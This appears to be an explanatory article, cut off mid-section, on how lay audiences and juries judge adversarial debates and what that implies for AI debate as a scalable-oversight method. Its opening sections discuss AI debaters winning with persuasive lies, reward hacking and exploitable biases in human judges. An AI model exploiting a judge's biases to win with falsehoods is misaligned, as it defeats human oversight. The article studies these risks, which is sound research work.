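# Lay judges of adversarial argument: evidence from public debates, deliberative polls and juries, and what it predicts for AI debate

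## What does it mean for a debate to make a judge more accurate?

A lay judge is someone who must decide which side of a question is right without expertise in it. Jurors do this when two engineers disagree about why a bridge failed, and so do voters when economists disagree about a tax. Many institutions handle the problem through adversarial argument, in which each side has a reason to win and may answer the other, and the lay judge decides after hearing both. The hope is that the two sides will expose each other's errors, so the judge does not have to find them alone. Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, describe the expert witness as a paradox, because jurors need help with matters beyond their understanding but may have trouble following that help or choosing between two experts who contradict each other.

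Supervising AI systems now raises the same problem. Developers train AI models partly on people's judgments of the models' answers, and those judgments are of little use when people cannot tell good answers from bad ones. Methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot check unaided are called scalable oversight. In one of them, AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. This can only work if hearing both sides helps lay judges decide correctly, and people have long tested this on each other.

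### The AI debate proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game for two AI agents. Both agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each agent for winning.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which the judge had not considered. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The judge does not need to know much about Alaska, Bali or passports,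 because the agents are responsible for finding the considerations that matter.

In principle, this division of labour lets a weak judge settle questions it could not answer alone. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below a billion, and the judge can only add and check whether one number at a time is prime. Alice must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, Bob points again, and after about thirty rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues generalise this with a result from complexity theory. A judge limited to quick computations, listening to two perfect debaters, can settle any problem in the class PSPACE (roughly, whatever a computer can solve in a modest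 amount of memory, however long it takes). If the same judge instead checks a lone adviser's answer, it can settle only problems in the class NP, where solutions are quick to verify.

Irving and colleagues offer the result only as an analogy, since people are not algorithms. With human judges, their proposal rests on the premise that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the honest debater only has to show the judge one inconsistency. If the premise holds, the best way to win is to tell the truth, so training agents to win also trains them to be honest. Irving and colleagues write that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

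Their own experiment used a program as the judge. Two other programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, six in all. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of digits; with six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest side won 88.9% of games. Much of that advantage came from making the liar name its false digit in advance. When the liar didn't have to name one, and any mistake by the judge counted as a win for it, the honest side won 74.4% of games.

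The game differs from a trial in ways that affect how to read the human evidence. The agents choose what to argue and may even agree, whereas a barrister takes the client's side. An agent also loses if one of its points is refuted, even if the rest of its case stands. Experimenters usually assign the sides, because somebody has to defend the wrong answer to test whether it wins. Irving and colleagues still think legal argument is a useful analogy, and write that knowing when it leads to the truth would help people design AI debates.

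They also worry that if Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob may have no argument that works, because people tend to rate an argument by whether they accept its conclusion. OpenAI's public announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), states more bluntly that humans "might simply be poor judges". To make this worry precise, Kovařík and Carey propose in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) to rate a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer, assuming that both debaters argue as well as they can. The most persuasive answer is the correct one for a system of equations or a game of Go, but when the choice is between two immigration policies, a misleading argument may let a compelling lie win.

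### The case for experiments with people

Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that research on machines alone could not settle whether people are good enough judges. In their view, a biased judge who adjusts when someone points out the bias will reach better answers through debate, but a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it, and training will then make them do it more. This suggests that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms judges below it. Irving and Askell called the threshold only an intuition, and they did not know which side of it people are on.

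AI systems could not hold a serious debate in 2019, so they proposed that people should play the debaters as well. They list conditions for a useful experiment:

- The researchers must know the true answer, or they cannot score the result.
- The false answer must be plausible, or honesty wins for uninteresting reasons.
- The debaters must know more than the judge.
- The judge must be able to check something. Nobody can usefully debate a coin toss that the judge never sees.
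- A liar's hesitation or tone of voice must not give the game away, since an AI system might show neither.

The debaters must also be good at debating, which may be the hardest part to arrange. If the debaters assigned to lie are reluctant or out of practice, honest debaters will win in the experiment but could still lose to more skilled liars elsewhere.

Their informal trials show how easily such a test goes wrong. Two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest expert didn't notice the misunderstanding, so it was never corrected. In another debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and all the judges, including several who only read the transcript, picked the honest side. Two debates prove very little, but they suggest that details of format could outweigh the effect researchers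 are looking for.

Language models can now act as the debaters, and developers have begun to train models on debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training in which an AI judge scores the debates, which reduced behaviour that earns high scores without doing the task as intended. Research on human judges has moved more slowly. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate. AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, still calls for human trials, several of which it says were inspired by Irving and Askell. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, call the human judgments behind AI training "strikingly under-examined".

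### Changing minds and getting it right

If 30 of 100 listeners support a motion before a debate and 50 support it afterwards, the debate has shifted opinion by 20 points. Whether the audience is now better informed depends on whether the motion is true, which cannot be determined by counting votes. Accuracy is the share of judgments that match a ground truth, a correct answer that the researchers know independently of the debate.

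Much research measures only whether judges' views shifted. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* looks back on experiments about psychological testimony, all of which tested whether an expert had the intended effect on verdicts. The expert always did, but this test counts an effect whether jurors believe good science or bad.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) separate influence from accuracy in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They generated debates about detective stories with known culprits, then added jargon, fallacies or other rhetorical devices to the side accusing either the culprit or an innocent suspect. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side had the devices. This shift measures influence rather than a gain in accuracy, because the devices helped true and false accusations alike.

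Once there is a ground truth, a researcher can split the judges into those who were right before the debate and those who were wrong, and count the switches in each group. Let A be accuracy before the debate. The correction rate, c, is the share of initially wrong judges who become right. The reversal rate, r, is the share of initially right judges who become wrong. Accuracy after the debate, A′, then has two parts, the judges who were right and stayed right and the judges who were wrong and switched:

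A′ = A(1 − r) + (1 − A)c

Subtracting A from both sides gives the change:

A′ − A = c − (c + r)A

The change in accuracy is zero at the break-even point, A* = c/(c + r). Groups that start below A* become more accurate after the debate, and groups that start above it become less accurate.

Suppose a debate corrects 40% of the judges who start out wrong (c = 0.40) and misleads 15% of those who start out right (r = 0.15). If 40 of 100 judges start out right, the debate misleads 6 of them and corrects 24 of the other 60, so accuracy rises from 40% to 58%. If 80 start out right, it misleads 12 and corrects 8, so accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. The break-even point is an initial accuracy of 0.40/0.55, or about 73%. Accuracy falls in the second group, even though wrong judges are much more likely to switch than right ones, because the group starts with four times as many right judges as wrong ones.

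Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived the same identity for language models that revise their own answers in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. On a set of school mathematics problems, revision raised the accuracy of the small model Llama3-8B-Instruct from 71.0% to 78.1% but lowered that of GPT-4 Turbo from 93.6% to 92.1%. GPT-4 Turbo spoiled a smaller share of its right answers (3.2%, against 8.3%), but it also corrected a smaller share of its wrong ones, and it started above its break-even point of about 88%.

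If c and r stayed fixed over repeated rounds, accuracy would approach the break-even point from above or below, as a derivation in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) implies. Both groups in the worked example would move towards 73%, and the initial gap between them would disappear. But real rates probably change. The identity is true by arithmetic for any group whose rates have been measured, but applying those rates to a different group is a prediction that could be wrong. People who start at 80% often know more, or face easier questions, and may be harder to mislead.

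The formula also shows that accuracy can rise when judges learn nothing from the debate. Judges who ignored a two-sided debate and tossed a coin would have c = r = 0.5, which puts the break-even point at 50%, so a group starting at 40% would gain ten percentage points. Judges are telling good arguments from bad only if c exceeds r, which puts the break-even point above 50%. This matters for studies that recruit people with mistaken beliefs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and coin tossing would have produced about half of that rise.

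Reporting c and r separately can change what a result seems to mean. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recorded people's answers before and after they heard either two AI debaters or one AI adviser. Among judges with mainstream views on COVID-19, their figures imply almost the same correction rate with debate (43%) as with the single adviser (42%), but a much lower reversal rate (13% against 36%). For these judges, nearly all of debate's advantage came from fewer right answers being changed to wrong ones.

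### What to compare a debate with

Suppose judges are right 65% of the time after a debate. Whether that is good depends on what it is compared with, and researchers have used several baselines.

Comparing judges' answers before and after a debate shows whether individuals moved towards the truth. It is also the only comparison that yields c and r. Carro and colleagues chose it over a comparison with a separate group that answered without help because they wanted to see movement in both directions. Its drawbacks are that people may cling to an answer once they have given it, and that some would have improved on a second look without a debate.

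Comparing the judges with a separate group that answers without help shows whether the judges needed the debate. If both groups score 65%, the debate did not improve accuracy, regardless of how the judges answered before it.

Comparing debate with a single adviser shows whether having an opponent matters. In this condition, called consultancy, one adviser, who may have to defend the wrong answer, tries to persuade the judge and takes questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday oversight has this form, since a person using a chatbot usually has one model's answer to accept or reject. But the usual experiment is harsher than everyday use because it gives the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%. If the adviser were right 90% of the time, the same judge would score 90% and easily beat the debate.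 Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

Comparing a debate with a neutral summary of the same facts shows whether the arguing itself makes judges more accurate. Debaters also give the judge information, and the judge might learn just as much from a page of notes by someone with no stake in the answer. If judges who read the notes also reach 65% accuracy, the improvement came from the information.

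In many experiments on AI debate, the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot see. The accuracy of other judges who read the whole text gives a rough ceiling for the accuracy of judges who only see the debate. If a debate raises judges' accuracy from 55% to 65%, and readers of the text score 90%, then the debate has closed 10 points of the 35-point gap.

Kenton and colleagues ran several of these comparisons at once, with AI models as the judges. The judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser on every task. Compared with no help, debate improved accuracy when the debaters could quote from an article the judge couldn't see, but it made little or no difference on most other tasks. Judges who could read the article themselves were more accurate still. Whether these results count as a success therefore depends on the comparison. Irving and Askell had already suggested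 aiming for relative findings, because they thought the result that one format reliably beats another was more likely to hold for future AI systems than any particular accuracy figure.

### Sensitivity and scepticism

A judge who hears an expert attacked may respond with sensitivity, which means trusting good evidence more than bad, or with scepticism, which means trusting all of it less. Levett and Kovera found scepticism in *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors*, where an opposing expert made mock jurors doubt all the expert testimony, whether it was sound or flawed.

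General skepticism is easy to confuse with sensitivity to the quality of evidence when a study tests only one kind of evidence. Imagine jurors who believe sound testimony 70% of the time and flawed testimony 50% of the time. After they hear an opposing expert, the figures fall to 50% and 30%. A researcher who tested only flawed testimony would report that the opposing expert worked, because belief in the flawed testimony fell by 20 points. But belief in sound testimony fell by the same amount, so the jurors distinguish the two no better than before. If the figures had become 70% and 30%, the jurors would have become more sensitive.

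The effect on accuracy depends on the mix of cases. A juror counts as right if they believe sound testimony or reject flawed testimony. If half the testimony is sound, the jurors start at 60% accuracy. The sceptical jurors stay there, and the sensitive ones reach 70%. If four-fifths of the testimony is flawed, scepticism alone raises accuracy from 54% to 66%. If four-fifths is sound, it lowers accuracy from 66% to 54%. Blanket distrust can therefore look like good judgment in a study where most testimony is flawed, and researchers need both sound and flawed testimony to distinguish the two. When a debate judge must pick a side, distrusting both debaters equally mostly leaves the judge with the prior answer, and both c and r shrink towards zero.

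The main sources of evidence about human audiences differ in how well they can measure accuracy. Oxford-style debates measure opinion shift by having the audience vote on a motion before and after, but few motions have an answer that anyone could look up. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after balanced briefing, group discussion and questions to competing experts. It measures attitudes, which usually have no ground truth, but often also tests factual knowledge, where answers can be marked right or wrong. In a jury trial, there is a fact about whether the defendant did it, but researchers rarely know it and have to use substitutes such as the presiding judge's opinion. In mock jury studies, participants decide a simulated case, so researchers can plant a flaw in the testimony and see whether jurors give that testimony less weight, even when the case has no correct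 verdict.

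## Do staged debates change their audiences' minds?

Much of the evidence on Oxford-style debates comes from Intelligence Squared US, a series founded by the philanthropist Robert Rosenkranz and now called Open to Debate. Two or three experts on each side give seven-minute openings, spend about half an hour arguing with each other and taking questions, and then give two-minute closings. The audience votes before and after the debate, choosing for, against or undecided. The side that gains more percentage points between the two votes wins, as the moderator John Donvan explained in Slate (2015).

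Drutman (2016), in *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US*, analysed the 119 debates the series had held since 2006. Drutman excluded undecided votes and compared each side's share of the remaining votes before and after each debate. On average, opinion moved 10.3 percentage points towards the winner. The median shift was 15.3 points for motions on science and technology and 7.6 points for motions on politics. Drutman's explanation is that audiences probably know least about science and technology, and that party loyalty gives them less guidance there. A few motions gained far more than the average, including "Men Are Finished" (46 points) and "Ban College Football" (37 points).

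These audiences aren't typical. Drutman calls the sample small and nonrepresentative, since people choose to attend. Rosenkranz, interviewed for Clearer Thinking's *Contempt-free public discourse* (2025), agreed that the audience selects itself, and put the share of people who arrived with an opinion and changed it at around 30%. The organisers also look for motions with good arguments on both sides, and they never held a debate on abortion itself because Rosenkranz thought nobody would budge.

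The 10.3-point average is also hard to interpret because the winner is whichever side gained more. The average shift towards the winner would therefore be above zero even if opinions drifted at random. The figure shows that audiences' opinions change, but not whether the better case changed them.

### Where a swing comes from

Suppose 100 people hear a debate. Beforehand, 30 are for the motion, 50 are against it and 20 are undecided. Afterwards, 45 are for, 50 are against and 5 are undecided, so the motion wins because its support grew by 15 points and the opposition's didn't grow. These totals could mean that 15 undecided listeners came down in favour and nobody else moved. They could also mean that 20 opponents became supporters, 12 supporters became opponents, and 7 undecided listeners came down in favour and 8 against. In the second case, 32 of the 80 people who arrived with an opinion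 changed it, compared with none in the first.

Vote totals sometimes show that people abandoned the side they started on. *Leveraging Linguistic Content and Debater Traits to Predict Debate Outcomes* (Paxton and Dale, 2014) lists the votes for several debates. For "California is the First Failed State", support rose from 31% to 58% and opposition from 25% to 37%. The undecided share fell from 44% to 5%, which is enough to explain both gains. For "Ban College Football", support rose from 16% to 53% while opposition fell from 53% to 39%, so at least 14 people in every 100 must have abandoned their opposition.

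From 2012 Intelligence Squared also recorded how individual audience members changed their votes, and *Winning a Debate*, a statistical analysis of 88 debates, uses these records to test the scoring rule. In June 2018 the motion was "Trigger Warning: Safe Spaces Are Dangerous". Support slipped from 57% to 56% and opposition rose from 25% to 35%, so the opponents won. But the supporters had converted 44% of the opposing camp, lost only 26% of their own, and won more of the undecided (39% against 33%). They lost the debate because their camp was larger to begin with, so the 26% who left it made up about 15% of the audience, while the 44% they converted made up only 11%. In all, about a quarter of the audience swapped sides, many more than the net changes suggest.

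The economist Bryan Caplan points out in *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results*, on Bet On It, that under the official rule someone who defends a position nobody holds at the start cannot lose. One could instead award the debate to the side that converts the larger share of both its opponents and the undecided, which would reverse the winner in six of the 88 debates. But this rule has the opposite bias. Sides that start with at least half the vote nearly always win, because they have fewer people left to convert and so a few converts are a large share.

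### Why popular positions lose ground

The economist Robin Hanson debated Caplan before an audience that strongly favoured Caplan's position at the start and less so at the end. In *Why Refuse To Debate*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson checked 27 Intelligence Squared debates and found that the side with less initial support almost always gained. Drutman later found the same tendency in the full set of 119 debates, but mostly in those on science and technology. In debates on economics and politics, a popular position was about as likely to gain as an unpopular one. In *Winning a Debate*, the pattern appears only among motions that started with at least 60% support, which lost six times out of seven.

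Hanson guesses that a view given half the time in a long, high-profile argument starts to seem closer to half right. If so, debates would do harm whenever most of the audience was right to begin with.

Alex Tabarrok, another economist, discussed the same data in Marginal Revolution's *Debating Economics* (2009). He reasoned that if the teams are evenly matched, an audience that starts split 70–30 should on average finish that way, because new information shouldn't push people in a predictable direction. The observed drift towards an even split could arise if equal fractions of both camps switched. If 10% of each side changes its mind, for example, a 70–30 split becomes 66–34. The correction and reversal rates used earlier for accuracy are then equal, and the break-even point is 50%, whichever side is right. Tabarrok doubted this explanation because opinion in the wider world often settles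 on a consensus, such as that the moon isn't made of cheese, rather than drifting towards an even split.

Tabarrok's own answer was that many "undecided" voters are lying. In one debate, 30% of the audience claimed to have no view on whether it is wrong to pay for sex. It seemed unlikely that so many people had heard nothing persuasive in ten years and then made up their minds in one evening. The scoring rule rewards such lying, since a supporter who first votes undecided adds a point to their side's final gain. But this strategic voting favours the less popular side only if its supporters do more of it. A reader replying to Hanson on Overcoming Bias suggested that they might, out of a habit of hiding unpopular views. Another reply noted that sincere indecision could have a similar effect. If an audience starts at 60% for, 20% against and 20% undecided, and the undecided split evenly, the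 smaller side's share of decided votes rises from 25% to 30% without anyone switching sides.

Regression to the mean could also contribute. An unusually lopsided first vote is more likely than others to contain an error in the popular side's favour, and a second vote without that error will be closer to even. Much of the audience would have to share the error, because individual slips mostly cancel out. Even if 400 people all voted by tossing coins, the result would typically land within two or three points of 50%.

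Caplan proposed an error of this kind to explain his loss in a 2013 debate on the motion "Let Anyone Take a Job Anywhere". His side fell by 4 points and the other rose by 28, according to Bet On It's *Debate Results*. On Econlib (2013), he argued that many people had first voted "metaphorically", to show broad support for immigration, and that the debate only made them read the motion literally. He admits that this explanation is self-serving and that his main evidence is a teammate who fitted the description.

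Nobody has separated these explanations with an experiment. Equal speaking time can't fully explain the drift, since speakers also get equal time on economics and politics, where Drutman found much less drift. Another of Hanson's readers was more hopeful and thought the drift might show that debates work, if the positions gaining ground are correct but counterintuitive. Testing that requires motions with a known answer.

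### The Danish television debates

The Danish television series *Town Parliament* had a more representative audience. The Danish Broadcasting Corporation aired its 37 one-hour debates between 1975 and 1985, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 18. Kock, Jørgensen and Rørbech (1998) studied all 37 results and the 31 surviving recordings in *Rhetoric That Shifts Votes*.

In each programme, two debaters, often prominent people, argued for their own views. Each debater called three witnesses and questioned each one for four minutes, and the opponent then cross-examined the witness for three. About 100 randomly sampled residents of Silkeborg, a town whose party support mirrored the country's, sat as jurors for three or four debates. They voted yes, no or undecided by secret push-button, once after both debaters had outlined their views and again after the closing speeches.

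The jurors moved less than Rosenkranz's audiences. Records of how individual jurors moved survive for 20 of the debates. On average, about 10 jurors were undecided in the first poll, and eight of them later took a side. Of the other 90, about nine switched sides and two became undecided, so roughly one in eight people with an opinion changed it. The jurors may have moved less partly because of the sampling and partly because they had already heard both sides in brief before the first poll.

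In Silkeborg, debaters who started in the minority gained more votes than their opponents exactly as often as debaters who started in the majority. This counts against the ideas that equal time always helps the weaker side and that the same fraction of each side switches. But the first vote came after the opening statements, which could already have cleared up a misreading of the motion or made the unpopular view seem respectable.

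Kock and colleagues then looked for what winners had in common. For each feature, they counted only debates in which one debater had it and the other didn't, and they left out ties.

| Feature of the debater or the case | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Had the last word when questioning witnesses | 19 | 2 |
| Used firm, directive gestures | 13 | 2 |
| Spelled out the limits of the claim | 12 | 3 |
| Had an intense gaze | 11 | 0 |
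| Rested the case on one main reason | 11 | 3 |
| Had a full university degree | 10 | 2 |
| Called professional researchers as witnesses | 9 | 2 |
| Had a witness describe a relevant, weighty case first-hand | 9 | 2 |
| Got more laughs than the opponent | 6 | 14 |
| Used decidedly more statistics than the opponent | 4 | 7 |
| Accused the opponent of a hidden agenda | 2 | 7 |
| Gave several independent reasons | 2 | 12 |
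| Spoke in a monotone | 1 | 10 |
| Argued from ideological principles | 0 | 8 |

The jurors usually could not tell who held a degree, so Kock and colleagues think academic debaters won because they were better at supporting a case. Members of parliament did no better than anyone else. The typical winner pressed one point, backed it with concrete cases and asked the audience to accept a limited claim. Kock and colleagues conclude that these audiences voted for "evidence and thoughtful reasoning".

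That is a generous reading of the counts. The jurors do seem to have disliked insinuation and slogans, and nothing suggests they rewarded hostility, since clearly hostile debaters won four and lost four. But using statistics didn't help, and gaze, gesture and voice were associated with winning about as strongly as anything in the arguments. A speaker with a false case can also use firm gestures and make a modest claim.

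The study was also exploratory. Kock and colleagues tested dozens of features without a prior hypothesis, and they warn against taking their significance tests literally. Luck alone produces a record of 10 wins and 2 losses or better about once in fifty tries, so a few of the features they tested should show one by chance. A 19–2 record is too lopsided to explain this way. However, the three researchers coded the debates themselves, knowing who had won, and it takes judgment to decide whether an exchange ended on a debater's important point. They got the 9–2 record for first-hand cases only after removing five debaters whose cases they considered irrelevant or trivial. They acknowledge the risk of bias, but argue that having no theory to defend made it less likely.

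### What winning speakers do

Software can code transcripts without any information about the result. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, used it to track how ideas passed between the teams in 108 Intelligence Squared debates. They identified the words that most distinguished each side's opening speeches and measured how much that side kept using them. They also identified words that one side introduced during the discussion and the other side then used at least twice.

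Winners took up more of their opponents' new points than losers did. In a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", the opponents said that young people had an advantage as "digital natives". The supporters, who went on to win, replied that an older generation had founded the companies that made young people digital natives. Three readers checked a sample of 50 such points. The other side challenged the point in 26 cases and supported it in seven. In another 13, the software had matched a word that the two sides used for different ideas.

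Measures of this kind predicted the winner in 63% to 65% of debates, compared with 50% for guessing. Applause and laughter did about as well (60%), but the amount each side spoke did not help predict the winner. Audiences therefore seem to favour speakers who engage with the other side, which would suit a judge who relies on debaters to expose errors. However, the transcripts can't show whether the speakers' challenges were correct.

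Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, asked whether substance matters as well as style. They divided 118 debates into topics and had a model infer which topics were strong for which side. In a debate on abolishing the death penalty, for example, the execution of innocent people is a strong topic for abolition, however a speaker phrases it. A model using only style predicted the winner in 66.1% of debates, and adding topic strength raised this to 73.7%, or about nine more debates.

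"Strong" here means persuasive, because the model learned it from who won. Better evidence comes from three people who rated topics in 20 of the debates without seeing the results. They judged 44.4% of topics strong for the eventual winners and 30.1% strong for the losers. Their agreement was low, but all three found more strong topics on the winning side. This suggests that audiences respond to arguments that outsiders also consider good, though an argument can sound good to both groups and still be wrong.

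Paxton and Dale had about 95 students rate photographs of each of the 229 debaters in 48 debates, and used software to count pronouns, hedges such as "maybe", and negative emotional words. Attractive speakers did better when they supported the motion and worse when they opposed it. Negative language from either team went with wins for the opposing side, and hedging made no clear difference. It is hard to see why looks should help only one side, since the organisers could have worded most motions the other way round. The analysis may be at fault, because it treated over 6,000 speaking turns as separate observations although they share only 48 results, which can make chance patterns look significant.

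The wording of the motion may still matter. Mart (2020), in *Winning a Debate at The Soho Forum*, counted results from another New York series. Libertarian speakers won nine and drew one of the ten debates in which they opposed the motion, but won only seven of the 13 in which they proposed it. The opposing speaker also speaks last, so speaking order could explain the difference.

Some of these findings don't hold everywhere. In Denmark the funnier side usually lost, while Zhang and colleagues found that winning teams in New York got more laughter during the discussion. None of the studies assigned speakers or styles at random, as experiments on style and prior belief do. A team with a strong case may find it easier to be lively and to answer objections, so audiences could be responding to the strength of the case itself.

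### Decided and undecided listeners

Converting an opponent shifts the margin by twice as much as winning over an undecided voter, because it also takes a vote from the other side. In the Danish debates, opponents also far outnumbered undecided voters. Kock and colleagues noticed that some debaters mainly won undecided votes, using ideological appeals and categorical statements, while others mainly converted opponents, using concrete cases and a moderate tone. Those who converted opponents were more likely to win, but this was an impression from incomplete data, which the researchers did not test statistically.

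Longpré, Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Persuasion of the Undecided*, used far more votes, taken from debate.org, a website where people debated in writing and readers recorded which side they agreed with before and after. They used models to predict which debater had persuaded each of 4,360 undecided readers and 2,642 readers who switched sides. In both groups, predictions were about 67% accurate using only the language of the debate and about 61% accurate using only facts about the reader. Always guessing the more common answer was 57% accurate for undecided readers and 59% accurate for those who switched.

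The most useful fact about a reader for prediction was how closely their opinions on other issues matched each debater's. This was true even of readers who called themselves undecided, which lends some support to Tabarrok's suspicion that such people already lean one way. Longpré and colleagues also suggest that content matters more to undecided readers and style more to decided ones. The evidence for that is thin, since predicting each group's responses with the other group's best set of language measures changed accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points. Their sample also contains only people who were persuaded, so it can't show how many readers didn't change their minds.

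### Election debates and how long shifts last

Televised election debates reach far larger audiences and seem to move them far less. Le Pennec and Pons (2023), in *How do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, combined surveys from 62 elections in ten countries between 1952 and 2017. Interviewers asked people before the election how they intended to vote, then asked the same people afterwards how they had voted. If a debate helps voters decide, the intentions of people interviewed just after it should match their eventual votes more often than those of people interviewed just before it, by more than the steady rise as election day approaches.

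Le Pennec and Pons found that 56 election debates in seven countries did not change voters' minds, even among people who said they had watched. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than half a percentage point. The method compares each person's voting intention with their actual vote, so it would also detect a debate that pushed equal numbers of people in opposite directions. Some voters were open to persuasion, since between 17% and 29% made up their minds in the last two months before the vote. Those voters changed their views of the candidates and of which issues mattered most, but hardly changed their policy preferences.

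A candidate debate differs from a debate on a motion in ways that could explain much of this. Viewers are choosing between parties they may have known for decades, and they hear about the candidates from many other sources. By contrast, *Debates*, an experiment in Sierra Leone, where information is scarce, found that public screenings increased political knowledge and changed how people voted. In Drutman's figures, too, the largest shifts were on the subjects that audiences probably knew least about. A lay judge facing an unfamiliar technical question also knows little about the subject, and so may be easy to move in either direction.

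Timing is another possible explanation. Le Pennec and Pons cite a laboratory experiment in which 145 people's ratings of the candidates changed substantially right after the final US presidential debate of 2004. Their surveys detected no effect one to three days after a debate, and they infer that the effects fade quickly. However, some of the experiment's participants may have changed their opinion of a candidate without considering a different vote.

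Other political messages also seem to lose their effect quickly. Hill, Lo and colleagues, who used data on election advertising in *How Quickly We Forget*, note that studies that test how long persuasion lasts typically find that it fades rapidly, sometimes almost as soon as the message ends. Debate audiences may revert more slowly, because a two-hour debate gives people much more to think about than an advertisement does.

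Commentary after a debate can also affect who viewers think won. KPBS (2016) reported on an experiment about a debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Republicans who watched MSNBC's commentary were more likely to think Clinton had won than those who watched Fox's or none, and the gap between the two networks' viewers grew considerably over the following week.

Debates on motions have no comparable follow-up. The Danish polls and the Intelligence Squared votes both stop at the end of the debate. One of Hanson's readers suspected that a vote taken then mostly reflects which side's arguments people can remember, and suggested asking them again a week or a month later.

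## Do debate audiences move towards the correct answer?

Few motions in staged debates have an answer against which anyone could score the audience. Two Intelligence Squared debates came close, because each concerned a scientific subject on which specialists largely agreed. In March 2007 the motion was "Global warming is not a crisis". The novelist Michael Crichton, the atmospheric physicist Richard Lindzen and the geographer Philip Stott supported it, and three climate scientists opposed it. In December 2014 the motion was "Genetically Modify Food". The geneticist Alison Van Eenennaam and Monsanto's chief technology officer, Robert Fraley, supported it against two critics of the technology. Rosenkranz Foundation's *Standing the Heat* gives the votes for the climate debate, and WGBH's *Debate* (2015) gives them for the food debate:

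| Motion | Vote | For | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is not a crisis | Before | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| | After | 46% | 42% | 12% |
| Genetically Modify Food | Before | 32% | 30% | 38% |
| | After | 60% | 31% | 9% |

The 2007 audience moved away from the climate scientists. The undecided share barely changed, so the swing came mostly from people who had initially thought warming was a crisis. At least 15% of listeners gave up that view, or about a quarter of those who had held it. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion* (Koehler, 2016) cites studies from 2009 to 2013 in which about 97% of experts and scientific reports agreed that humans are warming the climate. But the motion was about whether warming is a crisis, not what causes it. One of the scientists, Gavin Schmidt, told the audience that greenhouse gases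 were "very likely guilty", and a listener could believe this and still think "crisis" was too strong a word.

In the 2014 debate on genetically modified (GM) food, the audience moved towards the scientific consensus, at least on safety. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* lists the safety of approved GM foods as a robust finding, alongside human-caused climate change. Here too the motion covered more than safety, since critics also objected that farmers growing GM crops used more herbicide. Support rose by 28 percentage points while the undecided share fell by 29, so it's possible that nobody switched sides.

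The vote was also open to manipulation. According to Open to Debate's *Watch the Intelligence Squared GMO Debate* (2014), a campaign group led by Jeffrey Smith, a critic of GM food, told its followers to vote for GM food before the debate and against it afterwards. This would have produced a swing against GM food, so it can't explain the swing towards it and may have made that swing look smaller. Van Eenennaam (2024), in *A Decade Since IQ2 GM Food Debate*, recalls thinking it unlikely that facts would sway a city audience. Facts may not have been the only influence, though. Popular Science's *Are Views On GMOs Changing* describes both the winners' arguments and their delivery as clearer, and reports eight bursts of spontaneous applause for them against four for their opponents.

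A live debate can evidently move people towards a scientific consensus or away from it. Two results are too few to establish which is more common, and we cannot tell why these two differed because the speakers, the wording and the starting votes also differed. In 2007 most of the audience began on the scientists' side, so that side had more people to lose than to win over. The 2007 result fits the tendency of popular positions to lose ground in this series. In 2014 the sides started almost level, and more than a third of the audience was undecided.

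### Replying to a science denier

*Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) reports six online experiments with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States. The researchers controlled what each side said and kept everything else the same. In five of the experiments, participants learned about an invented disease, dysomeria, and a vaccine against it. They then heard or read a radio discussion in which a science denier argued that nobody should be expected to take a vaccine that isn't 100% safe, and that the health authorities couldn't be trusted. The other experiment used arguments against acting on climate change.

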